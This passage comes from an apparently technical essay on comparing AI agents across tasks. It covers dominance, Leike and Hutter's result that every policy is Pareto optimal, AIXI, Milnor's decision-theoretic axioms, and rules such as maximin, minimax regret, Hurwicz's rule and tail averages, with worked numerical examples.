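In the running example, the only case of dominance is B over C, so A and B are Pareto optimal among the three agents and C isn't. Pareto optimality can be easy to achieve. An agent that scored 0 on T1 to T3 and 0.61 on T4 would also be Pareto optimal, because no other agent in the group reaches 0.61 on T4.

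Dominance compares scores only within a task, so the tasks don't need a common scale. B would still dominate C if T4 were scored in euros and T1 in points. Dominance also never conflicts with the other criteria, because an agent that scores at least as high as another on every task has at least as high a minimum score and no larger a maximum regret.

### Agreement under every weighting

There is an exact link between dominance and averages. Suppose one agent has scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and another has $t_1, \dots, t_n$. Under weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, their means differ by

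$$\sum_i w_i s_i - \sum_i w_i t_i = \sum_i w_i (s_i - t_i)$$

If the first agent scores at least as well on every task, no term on the right is negative, so its mean is at least as high whatever the weights. Conversely, if it scores worse on even one task, putting all the weight on that task gives the first agent the lower mean. So the first agent scores at least as well on every task exactly when its mean is at least as high under every weighting.

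This remains true even if every task must have some weight. Suppose an agent trails another by 0.01 on one task and leads by 1 point on every other task. Its mean is still lower once that one task carries slightly more than 99% of the weight.

B's weighted score minus C's is $0.05w_1 + 0.10w_2 + 0.05w_4$, so B is ahead under every weighting except the one that puts all the weight on T3, where they tie. If B strictly dominated C, it would be ahead under every weighting.

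The drawback is that dominance often leaves two agents unranked. If each of $n$ tasks were equally likely to favour either agent, independently of the rest, one agent would dominate the other with probability $2 \times (1/2)^n$, which is 1 in 8 for four tasks and about 1 in 500,000 for twenty. Dominance should be more common than this in practice, because real agents that do well on one task tend to do well on others, but each added task can still break it.

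### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Over all computable environments, dominance fails completely. Leike and Hutter's theorem says that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, including one that does nothing. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose some rival policy dominates a policy $\pi$. The rival scores strictly better in at least one environment, so the two policies must act differently at some point while there is still reward to win.
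2. Find the first such point. Up to then, both policies have seen the same observations and taken the same actions.
3. Build an environment that replays those observations and rewards. If the next action is the one $\pi$ takes, the environment pays the full reward in every round from then on. After any other action it pays nothing, forever.
4. In this environment, $\pi$ scores higher than its rival, so the rival doesn't dominate $\pi$ after all.

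For example, suppose two drivers make the same choices at the first three junctions, but one turns left at the fourth and the other turns right. If ten rounds count equally, an environment that gives reward only after a left turn at the fourth junction gives the driver who turns left 0.7 more. Swapping left and right in that environment favours the other driver by the same amount, so neither driver dominates.

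Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments". They are computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because they contain only a finite list of observations and one action. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the proof to policies that choose at random. If $\pi$ turns left at the fourth junction with probability 0.6 and the other policy does so with probability 0.5, $\pi$ still scores higher in the environment, by 0.07 instead of 0.7.

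Excluding exotic environments does not avoid the result, because the environments behind it are very simple. The example needs only six states: one for each of the four junctions, one that always gives reward and one that never does. Such an environment is called a finite-state *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Partially observable" means that the agent may not be able to tell which state it is in (two junctions might look alike). Every policy is Pareto optimal in any class that includes all environments of this kind.

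### What this does to AIXI's optimality

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) proves that a policy with the highest weighted mean is Pareto optimal if every environment has positive weight. Any policy that dominated it would have a higher mean. AIXI maximizes such a mean, so it is Pareto optimal. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists this among the important results supporting AIXI's universal optimality.

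AIXI is still Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that every policy is, so this doesn't count in AIXI's favour. Hutter had described Pareto optimality from the start as only a necessary condition for being optimal, and that is still true.

Hutter also proved a stronger property, *balanced* Pareto optimality, which means that the weighted gains from switching from AIXI to another policy can't exceed the weighted losses. Suppose another policy scores 0.0001 less than AIXI in an environment that takes 10 bits to describe, and no less anywhere else. In an environment that takes 20 bits, it could gain at most 1,024 times that loss, or about 0.10. In one that takes 5 bits, it could gain at most 0.000003.

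Balanced Pareto optimality distinguishes AIXI from other policies, but only by reintroducing weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that a policy is balanced Pareto optimal exactly when it has the highest possible universal intelligence, so the property depends on the choice of reference machine, as universal intelligence does. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly describes AIXI as optimal on average under its prior, and notes that it does not get the highest reward in every environment.

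The no-free-lunch theorem similarly implies that no search method can dominate another. All methods have the same average performance when every function counts equally, whereas a dominant method would have a higher average. Hutter had already remarked in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that every search algorithm is Pareto optimal in that setting.

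### Where dominance regains content

Dominance becomes informative again when the class of tasks leaves out the environments that would defend a bad policy.

Dominance depends on which tasks are in the test set. B dominates C on the four tasks because nobody included one that suits C's habits. Adding tasks can remove dominance, but it can't create it unless the agents had tied on every earlier task. Dropping tasks can create it. For example, A strictly dominates B and C if T4 is dropped. A claim of dominance should therefore come with the reasons for choosing the tasks.

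Noise in measured scores also makes dominance hard to confirm, even where it holds, because one agent must score at least as high as the other on every task. Suppose every score in the table is a success rate that an evaluator estimates from 100 runs. B's estimates will then be at least as high as C's on all four tasks only about 31% of the time, mainly because of the tie on T3.

**Environments without traps.** The environments in Leike and Hutter's proof are traps, since one action settles all later rewards. The ten-lever example has no traps, and only one lever gives a reward. One policy always pulls lever 3. Another, the learner, starts with lever 3, tries the others in turn if it gets nothing, and stays with the lever that gives a reward. Over 1,000 rounds, both get the full score when lever 3 is the rewarding one. In the other nine environments, the fixed policy scores 0 and the learner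 scores at least 0.991, so the learner dominates.

A single trap undoes this. Suppose lever 3 gives a reward from the second round onwards, but only if the agent has never pulled another lever. The stubborn policy now scores 0.999, while the learner switches after the first round and scores 0.

Hutter gives a more general result for *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state. In this class, a policy that maximizes a weighted mean with positive weights approaches the best attainable average reward in every environment as the number of rounds grows. Its long-run average is therefore at least as high as any other policy's in every environment, and by this measure it dominates any policy that does worse in at least one. The choice of weights affects only how quickly the policy approaches the best average. The comparison does not account for losses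 along the way, because a long-run average does not change with any finite number of bad rounds.

**More options or more time.** An agent that knows its task and picks the best available option can't do worse when it gets extra options. In the earlier example with three outcomes, the agent that could bring about any of them scored 1 on every goal, while the one limited to two scored 1 or 0.5. The first agent therefore dominates the second without any weighting of goals.

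Extra options improve what an agent could do on each task, but an agent that doesn't know which task it faces may use them in a way that lowers its score. In the example with two doors, an agent that can open only the right door scores 0.65 in the original environment and 0.10 in the mirror image. If it can open both doors but can't tell the environments apart, it might choose at random and score 0.375 in each, which is less than its earlier 0.65 in the original environment.

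Alexander compares an agent with a copy that acts identically until it has earned a certain total reward and then skips every turn. Alexander proves that the copy can't earn more than the original in any environment if rewards are never negative and skipping always earns nothing. This holds even if the class contains traps and infinitely many environments, because the rule that skipping earns nothing excludes any environment that rewards the agent for stopping. If penalties are possible, stopping after reaching that total sometimes earns more, and the comparison then depends on how much risk the evaluator will accept.

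### Undominated agents and hidden weights

A policy that maximizes an average with positive weights is Pareto optimal. If there are finitely many tasks and we allow mixtures of agents, every Pareto optimal policy also maximizes some average. This is the *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald. We mix two agents by tossing a coin before the start to choose which one acts throughout. The mixture's expected score on each task is then the average of the two agents' scores, weighted by the coin's probabilities.

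With only T1 and T4, each agent is a point on a graph. Add an agent D, and a mixture that uses A and B half the time each:

| | T1 | T4 | Mean with half the weight on T1 | With two thirds on T1 | With 80% on T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.667 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.667 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.617 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.633 | 0.70 |
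| Half A, half B | 0.825 | 0.35 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.73 |

None of A, B and C dominates D, but the mixture of A and B does. No weighting gives D the highest mean. A has the highest mean when T1 has more than two thirds of the weight, and B has it when T1 has less.

The general argument uses a separating line. When plotted, the mixtures of the available agents fill a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If no mixture dominates an agent P, this region can't overlap the quadrant above and to the right of P, where every point is better on both tasks, because a shared point would be a mixture that dominates P. The quadrant is also convex, and two convex regions that don't overlap can always be separated by a straight line.

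This line passes through P, since P touches both regions. It can't slope upwards, because it would then cut into the quadrant. A line that slopes downwards, or is horizontal or vertical, has an equation $w_1 x + w_4 y = c$ with no negative weights, and we can rescale the weights to sum to 1. Every mixture lies on the line or on the side away from the quadrant, so none has a higher weighted mean than P. With more than two tasks, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

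Some of these weights may be zero, in which case an agent with the highest mean can still be dominated. For example, if all the weight is on T3 and only B and C are available, C ties with B for the highest mean even though B dominates it. This can't happen when all the weights are positive, and this half of the theorem doesn't need the number of tasks to be finite. Rougier sets its proof as an exercise in *HW4, Theory of Inference 2016/7*.

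The theorem implies that anyone who picks an undominated agent is acting as if they had weights. Choosing B over A on these two tasks is consistent with maximizing a weighted average only if T4 has at least a third of the weight. Someone who chooses by the worst-case criterion is also acting as if they had weights, as long as no mixture dominates their choice. In the example with two doors, the policy that tosses a coin has the highest minimum, and it also maximizes the mean when both environments have equal weight, as does every other policy.

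Assuming that agents can be mixed can change which one ranks highest. Suppose two specialists each score 0.95 on a different task and 0.10 on the other's task, while a generalist scores 0.50 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the specialists has a mean of at least 0.525, so the generalist never has the highest average. If the specialists can't be mixed, the generalist has the best worst-case score, 0.50 compared with 0.10. If they can, choosing between them by coin toss gives an expected score of 0.525 on both tasks, which beats the generalist. But somebody who needs at least 0.40 every time may still prefer the generalist, because the coin toss might select the wrong specialist for the task, which would score 0.10.

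Hutter asked when every Pareto optimal policy is optimal under some weighting. Leike and Hutter's answer for the class of all computable environments isn't much help. If only a finite number of rounds count, then for every deterministic policy there is a positive weighting under which only its actions are optimal. The link between undominated policies and averages therefore still holds, but every policy is both undominated and optimal under some weighting.

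### Letting environments vote

Dominance requires something like a unanimous vote. One could relax this by letting a majority of environments decide, but majorities can go round in circles:

| | First environment | Second environment | Third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Agent Q | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Agent R | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

P beats Q in two environments out of three, Q beats R in two, and R beats P in two, so majority voting across environments doesn't give a consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn individual voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a group ranking, and imposed two conditions. *Unanimity* requires the group to prefer one candidate to another if every voter does. *Independence* requires the group's ranking of two candidates to depend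 only on how the voters rank those two. With finitely many voters, the only methods that satisfy both are dictatorships, in which the group ranking always follows one particular voter.

Alexander's ultrafilter comparators, introduced above, rely on having infinitely many environments. One agent ranks above another if it earns more reward in every environment in one of the ultrafilter's winning sets. This rules out cycles because if P beats Q on one winning set and Q beats R on another, then P beats R on their overlap, which is also a winning set.

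The overlap rule also shows why three environments aren't enough to avoid a dictator. If the first and second environments formed a winning set, and the first and third formed another, the two sets would overlap only in the first environment, which would then determine every comparison. Any finite number of environments leads to a dictator in the same way.

With infinitely many environments, some ultrafilters have no dictator. These are called *free*. Alexander relies on Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann's 1972 theorem that every method satisfying unanimity and independence corresponds to an ultrafilter. His comparators would therefore be the only ones that meet Arrow's conditions. But he notes that other methods might exist, because an environment's votes on different pairs of agents are connected and so can't be arbitrary.

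Averages aren't among these methods because they use the size of each difference, which independence excludes. This can cause averages to behave strangely when agents form teams. In Alexander's simplest kind of team, one member takes over if the first observation is an even number and the other if it is odd. Suppose the two kinds of environment have equal weight:

| | Even | Odd | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
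| Strong agent 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Strong agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weak agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Weak agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A team of stronger agents can score lower than a team of weaker ones. If agent 1 handles even numbers and agent 2 handles odd ones, the stronger agents' team scores 0.5 everywhere, while the weaker agents' team scores 0.6. This cannot happen under Alexander's comparators, which rank one team above another whenever each of its members ranks above their counterpart.

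They avoid the reversal by ignoring the results from half of the environments. Either the even environments or the odd ones form a winning set, so the team always ranks equal to one of its members, however badly the other performs. If the even environments form the winning set, an agent could fail in every odd environment without dropping in rank.

With a free ultrafilter, the results in any finite set of environments also have no effect on the ranking. An agent that loses to another in a million environments and wins in all the rest ranks higher, no matter how large the losses. This is almost the opposite of universal intelligence, where a few simple environments can determine nearly the whole score.

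The part of the ranking that doesn't depend on the choice of ultrafilter is close to strict dominance, because all free ultrafilters rank one agent above another only if it wins in all but finitely many environments. Over all computable environments this never happens, because Leike and Hutter's construction has infinitely many variations (the environment could show any sequence of pictures after the decisive action). Any two policies that behave differently therefore each win in infinitely many environments, and some free ultrafilters favour one while others favour the other. Voting produces a complete ranking, but the choice of ultrafilter decides every comparison that dominance leaves open.

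### Comparing whole distributions of runs

So far, each score has been an average over runs. *First-order stochastic dominance* compares the full distribution of outcomes instead, and some benchmark studies use it to rank AI models. If $X$ and $Y$ are the outcomes of a run by two agents, $X$ stochastically dominates $Y$ when

$$P(X \ge t) \ \ge\ P(Y \ge t) \quad \text{for every threshold } t$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one threshold. Suppose one agent fails in 5% of runs, passes in 45% and does excellently in 50%, while another has 10%, 50% and 40%. The first agent passes or does better in 95% of runs against 90%, and does excellently in 50% against 40%, so it dominates.

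This comparison needs only the order of the outcomes. Suppose a pass is worth $a$ more than a failure and an excellent result $b$ more than a pass. With failure at 0, the expected utility is

$$a\,P(\text{pass or better}) + b\,P(\text{excellent})$$

The first agent has a higher value for all positive $a$ and $b$. In general, one agent stochastically dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the order, and higher under some. This is the earlier result about averages, with thresholds replacing tasks and steps in utility replacing weights.

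Stochastic dominance also removes a difficulty with counting optimization in bits, which is that changing the default distribution can reverse a ranking by expected bits. Bits never decrease as outcomes improve, so if one agent stochastically dominates another, no default can reverse their ranking. In the earlier four-outcome example of a reversal, the first agent was more likely to get the best outcome (50% against 0%), but the second was more likely to get at least the second best (99% against 50%). Neither stochastically dominated the other, so their ranking could depend on the default.

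One agent can dominate another task by task without stochastically dominating it, and the reverse is also possible. B dominates C on expected scores, but suppose B's expected score of 0.70 on T1 comes from complete success in 70% of runs and complete failure in the rest, while C scores 0.65 every time. C then reaches 0.60 in every run, and B does so in only 70% of them. B is more likely to reach 0.90, so neither stochastically dominates the other on T1, and B's higher expected score doesn't show which agent is more reliable.

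The opposite case arises when an evaluator pools runs from different tasks. Suppose each agent always gets the same score on a given task:

| | Dry roads | Wet roads |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Driver 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If half of the runs take place on each kind of road, the first driver's pooled scores are 0.5 and 0.9, and the second's are 0.4 and 0.8. The first driver stochastically dominates the second, despite scoring only 0.5 on wet roads to the second's 0.8. Pooling discards the information about which task each score came from. It also reintroduces weights, because each task's share of the runs acts as its weight. If 90% of the runs are on wet roads, the second driver scores at least 0.8 in 90% of runs and the first does so in only 10%, so the first no longer dominates.

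An evaluator can avoid this by requiring stochastic dominance on every task separately. An agent that meets this requirement also stochastically dominates when the tasks are pooled, whatever share each task has. But the evaluator still has to decide what counts as a separate task. In the driving example, neither driver dominates if dry and wet roads are separate tasks, but the first driver does if they are equally likely conditions within a single task.

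## Which principles decide between the criteria, and what lies between them?

Dominance does not rank A against B, the equal-weight mean ranks A higher, and both the minimum and regret rank B higher. One way to choose a criterion is to list the properties a sensible ranking should have and check which criteria have them. Milnor (1951) did this for choices whose results depend on an unknown state of the world, in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum published in 1954. His results apply to agents if we treat each choice as an agent and each state as a task.

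Luce and Raiffa (1957) discuss Milnor's ten axioms in their textbook *Games and Decisions*. In terms of agents and tasks, they are:

1. **Ordering.** The ranking covers every pair of agents and never goes round in circles.
2. **Symmetry.** Relabelling the agents or the tasks changes nothing.
3. **Strict dominance.** An agent that scores higher on every task ranks higher.
4. **Continuity.** If one agent ranks at least as high as another while their scores approach some limit, it also does so at the limit.
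5. **Linearity.** Changing the unit or the zero of all scores together changes nothing.
6. **Adding agents.** A new agent doesn't change how the existing agents rank against each other.
7. **Shifting a task.** Adding the same amount to every agent's score on one task changes nothing.
8. **Copying a task.** Including an exact copy of a task changes nothing.
9. **Mixing.** If two agents tie, choosing between them by coin toss is at least as good as using either one.
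10. **Adding lesser agents.** A new agent changes nothing if it is not the sole best on any task.

The tenth principle follows the wording of Puppe and Schlag (2006), *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*. Luce and Raiffa's version covers only new agents that an existing agent dominates.

Milnor compared averaging, maximin and minimax regret with a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Hurwicz's rule gives each agent a weighted average of its best and worst scores, $\beta \max_i s_i + (1-\beta)\min_i s_i$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the best. For each rule in the table, "defining" marks a set of axioms that no other rule satisfies in full.

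| Axiom | Equal-weight mean | Maximin | Hurwicz's rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Symmetry | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Strict dominance | defining | defining | defining | defining |
| Continuity | holds | defining | defining | defining |
| Linearity | holds | holds | defining | holds |
| Adding agents | defining | defining | defining | **fails** |
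| Shifting a task | defining | **fails** | **fails** | defining |
| Copying a task | **fails** | defining | defining | defining |
| Mixing | holds | defining | **fails** | defining |
| Adding lesser agents | holds | holds | holds | defining |

### Why no rule satisfies all ten

The result about averaging has a short proof for two tasks. Suppose one agent scores (0.9, 0.1) and another scores (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting 0.5 from both agents' scores on the first task and 0.1 from both on the second leaves (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). Swapping the tasks turns each agent's scores into the other's, so the shifted scores tie by symmetry. Shifting both agents' scores on a task by the same amount doesn't change how the agents compare, so the original scores tie as well.

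With more tasks, we can keep rearranging and subtracting until the same thing happens, so agents with equal totals always tie. If one agent has a higher total than its rival, the axiom on adding agents lets us bring in an imaginary agent that scores slightly lower than the first on every task and has the same total as the rival. The first agent strictly dominates the imaginary one, which ties with the rival, so the first agent ranks above the rival.

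Averaging fails the copying axiom. If the test in the running example includes T4 twice, A's mean falls from 0.725 to 0.60 and B's from 0.675 to 0.66, so B overtakes A. Their minimum scores stay at 0.10 and 0.60. Equal-weight averaging is the only rule that satisfies five of the other axioms together, so no rule can satisfy all ten.

### Counting the same task twice

The case for the copying axiom is that evaluators can divide up the possibilities in many ways. In Luce and Raiffa's example, an organism either stays put or moves. Weighting these possibilities equally gives staying put a weight of 1/2. If the evaluator lists moving left and moving right separately, that weight drops to 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about the organism.

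But the axiom has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose one agent fails the first of two tasks and succeeds on the second, while another does the reverse. They tie by symmetry. Copying the second task 98 times gives a test of 100 tasks, on which the first agent succeeds 99 times and the second only once, but under the axiom they must still tie. Luce and Raiffa give Hurwicz's defence that someone completely ignorant has no grounds for thinking the 99 cases are together more likely than the single one. This seems right for real copies, but it is much less convincing if the evaluator drew 100 different tasks from the kind of work the agent will do.

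Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, shows that the copying axiom causes trouble even without the axiom on shifting a task. His argument, with scores of 0 and 1, goes like this:

1. By symmetry, (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Copying the second task gives a tie between (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).
2. By symmetry, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) also tie.
3. So (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) tie, even though the first of these agents dominates the second.

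Milnor's axioms allow this because they require only *strict* dominance to decide a ranking. Anyone who thinks ordinary dominance should decide it too must give up the copying axiom or one of the others. Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret all violate ordinary dominance. Leximin repairs maximin by breaking ties with the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. It ranks (0, 1, 1) above (1, 0, 0) but ties (0, 1) with (1, 0), so copying affects its rankings again.

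Another method is to delete copies of tasks and then average. Luce and Raiffa point out that this makes the ranking of two agents depend on which other agents are present. Suppose one agent scores (1, 0, 0) on three tasks and another scores (0, 0.9, 0.9). The last two tasks look like copies because each agent scores the same on both, and deleting one leaves the first agent ahead by 0.50 to 0.45. If a third agent scores (0.5, 0.5, 0), the last two tasks no longer look like copies, so both are kept and the second agent leads the first by 0.60 to 0.33.

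Gustafsson suggests counting two states as distinct if some *possible* option would have different outcomes in them, even if that option is unavailable. He concedes that this would probably increase the number of states enormously. In tests of agents, it would make nearly every pair of tasks distinct, since one can usually imagine an agent that does better on one task than on the other.

### How the axioms lead to the worst case

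The tie between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) also explains where maximin comes from. The second agent does worse on the middle task, but both have the same best and worst scores. In Puppe and Schlag's summary of Milnor's proof, symmetry and the axiom on adding agents make the order of an agent's scores irrelevant. Dominance and copying then make everything between the highest and lowest scores irrelevant. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis reach a similar result from two axioms of their own, in a setting where one knows only each action's possible consequences.

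The mixing axiom also prevents the best score from affecting the ranking. The agents (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) tie, and choosing between them by coin toss gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), which the axiom requires to rank at least as high. Halving the best score therefore doesn't lower the agent's rank. Repeated halving brings the scores towards (0, 0, 0), so by continuity an agent that always fails ranks at least as high as one that succeeds on a single task. It can't rank higher, because that would contradict strict dominance and continuity, so the two tie and only the minimum score affects the ranking.

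The argument for minimax regret first uses the shifting axiom to make the best score the same on every task, then applies similar reasoning to the regrets.

Puppe and Schlag found a gap in this justification of maximin. Suppose one act yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, while another yields 1 and 10. Maximin prefers the second. If a recession can only yield 0 or 1, and a boom only 10, 20 or 25, the two states share no possible payoff, so symmetry can't be used to compare them. A rule that ignores recessions and takes the minimum over booms then satisfies all of Milnor's axioms for maximin, and it prefers the first act. In most tests of agents, this result doesn't justify leaving out a task that is hard for everyone, because an agent can score 0 on an easy task too, so the ranges of possible scores overlap.

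### When a new agent reverses the ranking

Minimax regret fails the axiom on adding agents if regret means the distance from the best agent present. Let X and Y compete on two tasks, and then let Z join them:

| | First task | Second task | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Z | 0.0 | 0.9 | | 0.6 |

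Without Z, the best score on each task is 0.6, and X ranks above Y. Adding Z raises the best score on the second task to 0.9, which doubles X's largest regret. Y's largest regret comes from the first task and stays at 0.4, so Y now ranks above X, although neither agent's scores have changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection. Luce and Raiffa illustrate it with a doctor who diagnoses tuberculosis when the only choices are yes and no, then learns that "undecided" is also allowed and changes the diagnosis to no.

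Sometimes a new option does carry information. Luce and Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who chooses salmon over steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also has snails and frog's legs. The diner hates both but switches to steak, because restaurants that serve them tend to be good. Similarly, Z's score of 0.9 shows that the second task is easier than X's and Y's scores suggested.

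Measuring regret from the best attainable score avoids the reversal. If a perfect score is possible on both tasks, X's largest regret is 0.7 and Y's is 0.8, regardless of which other agents are tested. If the best attainable scores are 0.6 and 0.9, Y's largest regret is smaller than X's, again regardless of the other agents. Milnor's theorem doesn't cover this version, because his tables contain only the scores of the available options. The evaluator also has to find out what is attainable, which may be much harder than testing a few agents.

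Comparing agents only two at a time doesn't help, because the results can form a cycle. Luce and Raiffa give three acts with payoffs (10, 5, 1), (0, 10, 4) and (5, 2, 10). If the act with the smaller maximum regret wins each pair, the first beats the second (5 to 10), the second beats the third (6 to 8), and the third beats the first (5 to 9).

### The case for averaging

Savage had proposed minimax regret, but the theory he built in 1954 leads to averages. His axioms require that a person's preferences between acts with uncertain results form a complete ordering without cycles, and that the preference between two acts not depend on the states in which both have the same result. They also require that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, not reverse a strict preference. Maximin violates this last requirement, because an outcome worse than all the others lowers the minimum no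 matter how small its chance.

Savage proved that a person who satisfies seven axioms of this kind must act as if maximizing expected utility with a single set of probabilities. For agents and tasks, this means ranking agents by a weighted mean over tasks. The theorem doesn't require equal weights or determine which weights are correct.

An average also depends on the score on every task. If C improved from 0.65 to 1.00 on T1, its mean would rise by almost 0.09, but its minimum would not change. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, maximin ranks a sure payoff of 0.00001 above an act that pays either 0 or a million.

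A further argument concerns consistency over time. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agents' scores count. If the coin lands heads, they do. If it lands tails, every agent gets 0 on T1 to T3 and 1 on T4. Before the toss, the expected scores are:

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.488 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.463 | 0.35 |

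Someone who goes by the minimum would choose A before the toss. If the coin lands heads, the original scores apply, and the same person would want to switch to B. A has the higher mean both times. Luce and Raiffa attribute the principle behind this example to the statistician Herman Rubin. Under this principle, adding a chance of a situation where the choice makes no difference shouldn't affect the choice.

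A defender of the worst-case criterion can answer that A is the safer choice before the toss, because the possible bonus on T4 helps it where it is weakest. The remedy, as with infra-Bayesian agents, is to choose a plan for the whole situation and keep to it. This works only if the evaluator doesn't reconsider when the coin lands heads.

The harder problem for averaging is finding the weights. Savage infers them from simple choices. For instance, an evaluator might choose between a prize if the next task is T4 and the same prize with a known probability $p$. T4's weight is the value of $p$ at which the evaluator is indifferent. Luce and Raiffa report the objection that people who forgot their answers and repeated the exercise might well arrive at quite different weights. In the running example, B overtakes A once T4's weight exceeds about 32%, so an evaluator whose answers vary between 25%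 and 40% hasn't settled which agent is stronger.

### The case for caution

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't want to follow Savage's axioms when the probabilities are unclear. In his example, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn in which the split between black and yellow balls is unknown. They choose between red and black in one case, and between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" in the other. *The Savage theorem and the Ellsberg paradox* reports that, for an urn with different colours, people most often choose red in the first case and the equivalent of "black or yellow" in the second.

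No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, since yellow wins in both. Both chosen bets have exactly known chances of winning. Ellsberg describes such people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

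Savage's defenders can treat these choices as mistakes that people would correct on reflection, though Ellsberg calls the behaviour deliberate and orderly. Ambiguity aversion may also be less common than the paradox suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the point at which people are indifferent between the clear and the unclear bets, and found that the aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Either way, how people usually choose doesn't settle how an evaluator should choose.

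Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms make caution precise. They keep a complete ordering, continuity and a form of dominance, and change two other things:

- *Certainty independence* replaces the coin-toss principle. Mixing in a fixed result must leave the ranking alone only if that result is the same in every state. If tails gives every agent 0.5 on all four tasks, the minimum ranks B first both before and after the toss.
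- *Uncertainty aversion* is the mixing axiom. A coin toss between two equally good acts may be better than either, because each can make up for the other's weakness.

These axioms lead to maxmin expected utility, which takes the lowest mean over a set of weightings. The result is an ordinary average if the set contains only one weighting, and the minimum if it contains all of them. Suppose an evaluator thinks T4 deserves between 20% and 40% of the weight, with the rest shared equally. All three agents then do worst at 40%, where A scores 0.60, B 0.66 and C 0.61.

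Hurwicz made a similar proposal, and Luce and Raiffa objected that some weightings in the set may be more reasonable than others. Putting weights on the weightings would express this, but it either produces an average again or raises the same question about the new weights. Even so, a range is often easier to defend than a single number. Here B ranks first for every range whose upper end is above 32%, so the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly where the range ends.

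### Rules in between

An evaluator who finds several criteria reasonable might let them vote, but this can go round in circles. Luce and Raiffa use three acts and three states:

| | First state | Second state | Third state | Minimum | Hurwicz's rule, $\beta = 1/4$ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 2 | 12 | −3 | −3 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| Second act | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Third act | 0 | 10 | −2 | −2 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

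Two of the three criteria rank the first act above the second, two rank the second above the third, and two rank the third above the first. A compromise has to be a single rule, and each of the following rules adds a parameter that someone must set.

**Hurwicz's rule** puts weight $\beta$ on an agent's best score and $1 - \beta$ on its worst. In the running example, A gets $0.10 + 0.85\beta$ and B gets $0.60 + 0.10\beta$, so A passes B when $\beta$ exceeds 2/3. Luce and Raiffa suggest finding $\beta$ from one choice. The evaluator compares an agent that scores 0 on one task and 1 on another with an agent that scores $x$ on both. If the two seem equally good when $x = 3/8$, then $\beta = 3/8$. Found this way, $\beta$ measures the evaluator's attitude, and it is hard to see what fact about the agents or tasks could show that the attitude is correct.

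The copying axiom also makes the rule ignore all scores except the highest and lowest. With $\beta = 3/4$, agents that score (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both get 0.75, but choosing between them by coin toss gets only 0.375. Luce and Raiffa think this counts against the rule, since the toss always selects one of two equally good agents. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that Hurwicz had characterized his rule by axioms before Milnor's paper, so the rule is more than an arbitrary compromise.

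The **tail average**, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is the mean score over the worst tasks or runs, with the fraction included as a parameter. Over the worst half of the four tasks, A scores (0.10 + 0.90)/2 = 0.50, B scores 0.65 and C scores 0.575. The tail average equals the minimum at 25% and the mean at 100%. A passes B at 80% if a partly included task counts in proportion.

The tail average uses more of the scores than Hurwicz's rule, so it can't satisfy the copying axiom. If the test includes T4 twice, the worst half consists of two and a half tasks, and A's tail average falls from 0.50 to 0.26. An evaluator could base the fraction on how concentrated a user's work might be, choosing the worst half if a user might work only on the hardest half of the tasks. The amount of data also limits the choice, because the worst 5% of 100 runs is only five runs.

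**Generalized means** keep all the scores but give low ones more influence. With an exponent $r$,

$$M_r = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

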